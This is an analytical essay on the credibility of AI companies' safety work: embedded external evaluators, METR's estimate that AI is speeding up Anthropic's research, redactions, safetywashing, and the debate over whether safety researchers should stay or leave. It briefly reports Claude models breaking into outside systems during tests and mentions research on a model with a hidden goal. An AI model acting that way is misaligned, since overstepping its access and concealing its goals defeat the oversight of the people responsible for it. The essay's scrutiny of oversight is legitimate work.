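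Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Von Arx argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. That would discourage employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

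Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. This seems right on the published terms. Transluce does have two protections, though: it will report which access requests OpenAI refused, and it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can therefore see findings that the public can't, although it belongs to the same organisation.

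### One estimate in several versions

METR's work on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what deeper access can achieve. In the public report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that it had an internal model that appeared stronger than its best public one and did not plan to release it.

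Anthropic also compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company publicly described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate there was a factor just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

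METR read the private version and calculated from its figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is 1.5% below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. The public wording, "less than two", was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but didn't show how close that guess was to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

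The line mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

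Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

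These numbers do not prove the August statement false, because Anthropic had compared its research with research done without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, AI alone would then have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level, which is still under 2. But AI was already helping somewhat during the earlier period, so the speedup over research done without AI would be higher than 1.8 times.

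Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could attribute the result to a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace. Adding the recent internal models made that explanation hard to defend and raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. METR could not have published results from those models under the terms that Transluce accepted at OpenAI.

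This is about the best example so far in support of the companies' defence. Anthropic let an outside organisation see figures that the public could not, tell readers that the company's wording had been less informative than it should have been, and publish a less comfortable estimate. In a securities filing five days later, the company said that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. But the correction came almost three months after the August report, which is a long time if progress is doubling in speed.

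### What readers have to take on trust

METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed these confidential details because they might help rival developers move faster. This applies the 2023 rule to the evidence in a safety assessment.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In remarks that Brinsa quotes from the Associated Press, he admitted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster.

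That is a serious reason, since anyone who fears a race in automated AI research should not want a public manual for it. But it is also convenient for a company with rivals, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing material would have helped those rivals. The redaction right in this assessment covered any non-public information, which is broader than the narrow redactions Anthropic described in October. The assessment began two months before that announcement, so it may not be a fair test of the new terms.

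METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what had been redacted. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

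*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has only powers that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. People also move between the organisations. Joe Benton, for example, moved from Anthropic to METR. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw.

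Refusing payment does not remove this problem, because an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason to keep that company happy. It is somewhat reassuring that METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May and Anthropic still widened METR's access five months later. But METR's published findings so far have not required Anthropic to stop anything, and METR agreed that the current risk was low. Nobody has yet seen what happens when an embedded evaluator concludes that a valuable model is too dangerous to keep training.

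Someone other than Anthropic and its chosen reviewer could check the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and proposes that Congress demand the full version. A government body with a legal right to the evidence would not depend on Anthropic's goodwill, and could examine it without revealing it to competitors.

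## How insiders answer the charges of capture and safetywashing

A government inspector with full access could tell whether a company's figures were right, but would find it harder to tell whether the company had asked the right questions. The comparison with tobacco is mostly about which questions companies choose to ask.

### The tobacco comparison

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla argue that big technology companies fund university research for much the same reasons that cigarette makers once did. The money makes a company look socially responsible, gives it some influence over universities' events and decisions, and steers individual scientists towards some questions and away from others. It also helps the company find sympathetic academics it can use later. They found that more than half of the AI faculty whose funding they could trace at four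 leading universities had taken money from such companies.

That count shows how many professors were exposed to influence, but not how many yielded to it. The rest of the argument relies on the history of the tobacco industry, which is damning. In 1954 American cigarette makers set up a committee to fund research on smoking and health. Much of the work it funded was respectable research on the basic biology of cancer and on causes other than smoking. The companies could benefit without anyone falsifying a result, because the scientists they funded were occupied with questions other than the harms of smoking.

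Abdalla and Abdalla wrote about grants to professors. A safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic is an employee, so the dependence is greater, though it is also more obvious. Outside researchers also have a harder time than those who studied tobacco. Epidemiologists could study smokers without asking Philip Morris, but anyone who wants a frontier model's training data needs its developer's consent. The AI companies compare well in another respect, since some of their safety researchers were worried about AI before they could make money working on it. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that Evan Hubinger, Benton's manager at Anthropic, had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since long before language models made money.

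Company leaders stress another contrast with tobacco companies, that they talk about the danger. Dario Amodei made the comparison himself in November 2025, when he told Anderson Cooper on CBS's *60 Minutes* that AI companies could end up like cigarette or opioid companies, which knew of dangers and kept quiet. Anthropic has since published information that a cigarette maker would have hidden, including its higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

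Amodei has been less forthcoming when pressed. In September 2026 Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and writes as So8res, Amodei turned to arguing that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned, was not mainly criticising Anthropic. Coxon rejected that reading almost immediately.

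Some readers also suspect that the warnings are advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to this view. It notes that Anthropic announced a model called Mythos Preview, saying it was too dangerous for the public, then two months later released Fable, a version with guardrails. But a company that believed its own warnings might have done the same, if it spent the two months building the guardrails.

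Even if the companies disclosed every danger they knew of, they would answer only half of the tobacco charge, which is about who chooses the research questions as well as about concealment. In *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, complains that since its first safety policy Anthropic has paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to harm from today's products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. The gaps that Strauss and colleagues found in company research, for instance on addictive features and medical uses, fit this complaint, and Amodei's warnings about catastrophe would not fill them.

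A proper reply would describe how projects are chosen and who can stop them. Only partial answers exist. For example, an outsider from Apollo Research proposed the reward-seeking study that used OpenAI's private checkpoints, so the company's staff did not pick that question, though they did have to agree to it.

### When safety work also sells

Researchers can sometimes measure safetywashing. Ren and colleagues (2024), several of them at the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, tried to do so in *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of then-current models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning and reduced each model's results to a single capability score, which captured about three quarters of the variation between models. Then they checked how closely scores on a range of safety benchmarks correlated with capability scores. If the correlation is strong for a benchmark, a company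 can report progress on safety merely by training a bigger model.

Several safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, which tests whether models can predict common moral judgements. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, had led the creation of ETHICS, so the study's criticism covered his own work. Other benchmarks had little to do with capability, and on a few, more capable models did worse. For example, they did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more about weapons.

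So the study does not show that safety research in general is really capability research. A truthful model is good even if scale alone made it truthful. But when the correlation is high, a safety team cannot take much credit for the improvement, because it would have happened anyway.

"Core Views" had defended commercially useful safety work a year earlier, with training on human feedback as its main example. Anthropic gave three reasons for counting that training as safety research. Later methods built on it, including Constitutional AI and automated red-teaming, in which models search for ways to make other models misbehave. The training also makes models more honest and easier to correct, so they can help with alignment research. And if safety work makes a model more valuable, developers have a reason to pay for more of it.

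The point about later methods is fair and holds up reasonably well under Ren's test. Scale alone produced models that continued a text fluently, and it took further training to make them follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. The point about incentives is weaker than it looks. If this kind of safety work is profitable, rivals with no interest in safety will do it too, and a safety-minded company adds little by doing it first. Such a company is most needed for safety work that doesn't make money. Anthropic partly concedes this when it adds that its methods for training better behaviour need not be commercially useful.

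Neither argument settles how much of a company's research falls on each side. That would take a list of projects with their budgets.

### Safety as a brand

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public.

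Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center's specific charges against Anthropic. The company presents recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI) to investors as a core advantage. In February it removed its unilateral commitments to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to the dangers of its models. It also lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

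The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, three Fields medallists in mathematics, the founder of the protest group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. This breadth is less impressive than it sounds, because people who think the danger is overblown and people who think it is dire can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical, for opposite reasons. Fields medallists also have no special knowledge of what happens inside an AI company. A few of the less famous signatories should count for more. Geoffrey Irving proposed the debate method with Amodei and Paul Christiano in 2018, Gretchen Krueger used to do research at OpenAI, and Stephen Casper led the paper on why black-box access is insufficient for audits.

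The statement says that Anthropic and its rivals are all racing and that only Anthropic sells itself as the safe one. It also does not call Anthropic more dangerous than the others, so the charge would apply even if Anthropic were the most careful company in the industry.

### Decisions that cost money

Amodei had already answered some of these charges in October, when he replied to Nathan Calvin. Calvin's nine complaints included the compute deals, an in-house chip team, the weakened scaling policy and a leaked draft bill. Calvin also noted that Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei called the chips, the compute and the use of AI in research ordinary business that predated his call to slow down, and defended the policy change as necessary flexibility.

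Amodei then offered his own list of things Anthropic had done for safety in the past year to its own disadvantage. It had supported SB 53, a California transparency law for large AI developers, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed Mythos, clashed with the US Department of War, backed export controls, refused to sell to companies based in China, and given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei thinks these acts far outweigh Calvin's list.

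Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive, but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced several of them. Another reason for caution is that, by Amodei's own account of the race to the top, responsible conduct attracts recruits and sometimes customers, so Anthropic recovers part of what it spends on it. Still, the decisions are hard to reconcile with caring only about profit, and refusing a whole country's customers is hard to explain as advertising.

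But Amodei chose the items, and a list of sacrifices cannot show that the company does more good than harm. Nobody has a common unit for weighing a stronger transparency law against a huge expansion in compute. It's also odd to treat AI-led AI development as ordinary business when Amodei himself gives it as a reason for slowing down.

The strongest evidence of capture on Calvin's list is probably Anthropic's letter to Congress about Claude models that had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic wrote that a misconfiguration best explained the incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals, but later walked this back. So when the company first explained an awkward safety finding to the people who might regulate it, it gave the explanation that suited it. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the letter better, and the correction counts somewhat in its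 favor.

The draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law, is harder to judge. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the company had turned its published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some things it wants. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that people understand a circulated bill to be what its sponsor is asking for. That seems right about how lobbying works, whatever Anthropic intended.

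### The case for staying

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the fullest argument for joining an AI company. He left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help write the document that sets out Claude's intended character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, he puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

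He went anyway, because he thinks Anthropic does more good than harm. A frontier company can study its own models and share the results, show the public alarming model behaviour, and push for good industry practice and regulation, and he judges Anthropic unusually likely to do these things. He isn't sure of this, and adds that it would not settle whether he should work there, because a person can do good inside a harmful institution if their own work counteracts the harm. He also admits he is wary of any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

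Carlsmith addresses the usual objections one at a time. He mostly accepts some, such as the worry that Anthropic is absorbing too much of the field's talent, and has taken precautions to address others. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he may write freely about everything else. He says he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if the job stops him from writing as he wants to.

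Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed at the company while saying much the same about the danger. After Coxon resigned in September 2026, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within a decade. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, whose team built the auditing game with the hidden goal, added that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees are more worried.

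Staff elsewhere have spoken up without leaving. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies, including senior OpenAI researchers, signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development.

### The case for leaving

Before resigning, Coxon spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood them well but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as careful. Since his job was training models, his resignation is weak evidence about whether a safety researcher should leave.

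Benton is a better comparison, having reported to Hubinger on Anthropic's safety team and sharing Hubinger's fears, yet choosing to move to METR. Benton argues that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety, that governments won't act while only the companies can see what is happening at the frontier, and that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. On this view, someone with inside knowledge does more good by helping outsiders see what is happening there. Benton does not say that safety research inside a company is worthless or that its researchers are insincere.

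In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, made the broadest appeal with an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He grants that there are real reasons to stay, above all that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. But he thinks their safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, partly because these efforts sometimes conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

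That concession is close to the access argument, and Bengio has responded to it by starting his own organization. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build AI that is safe by design, and he reports that Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. That is a tiny sum by the companies' standards. It would let researchers work independently, but it probably wouldn't pay for a frontier model.

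### How far to trust either side

Money is the obvious reason to discount those who stay. Carlsmith accepted equity in Anthropic, at least for now. He said he might give some of it away, but he also openly mentioned security, freedom and perhaps raising children. In the discussion under his essay, another Anthropic employee called equity a "tiny tiny fraction" of the pressures on his thinking, much smaller than the pressures from his social circle and his stable, high-status job. A reader objected that people do not notice everything that sways them.

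Both could be right. Bengio writes that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he was a university professor at the time. If so, paying safety staff in cash rather than equity would remove one bias but leave the larger ones in place.

Selection also distorts the picture. People who lose faith in a company tend to leave it, so current staff will sound more convinced than the whole group of people who have worked there. Most who leave never publish anything about it, and some may have been unable to. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, relays a critic's allegation that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and backed off only after OpenAI drew public criticism for a similar practice. Even people who are free to complain can't reveal confidential evidence, which is why David Robinson's judgment of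 OpenAI's culture is hard to act on.

Those who left have new commitments of their own. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero in the same letter that urges people to quit, and Benton's argument for outside scrutiny also supports Benton's new employer. Both are open about this, and neither stands to gain nearly as much as an early Anthropic shareholder.

Insiders are most credible when what they say goes against their own interests. Hubinger and Marks conceded that nobody knows how to align superintelligence while Anthropic, their employer, was preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Employees who left and those who stayed agree on that point and on the pressure of competition, so outsiders have good reason to believe them. They disagree about what would happen if the careful people left. Nobody on either side has seen that happen, and working at Anthropic doesn't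 help much in predicting it.

It would help if those who stay said in advance what would make them leave. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, has said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. Short of that, he would weigh what a pause might achieve, and he declined to name a capability threshold. Outsiders could hardly check this condition. Carlsmith's condition about his writing is smaller but easier to check, because anyone can look up what he has published since he joined.
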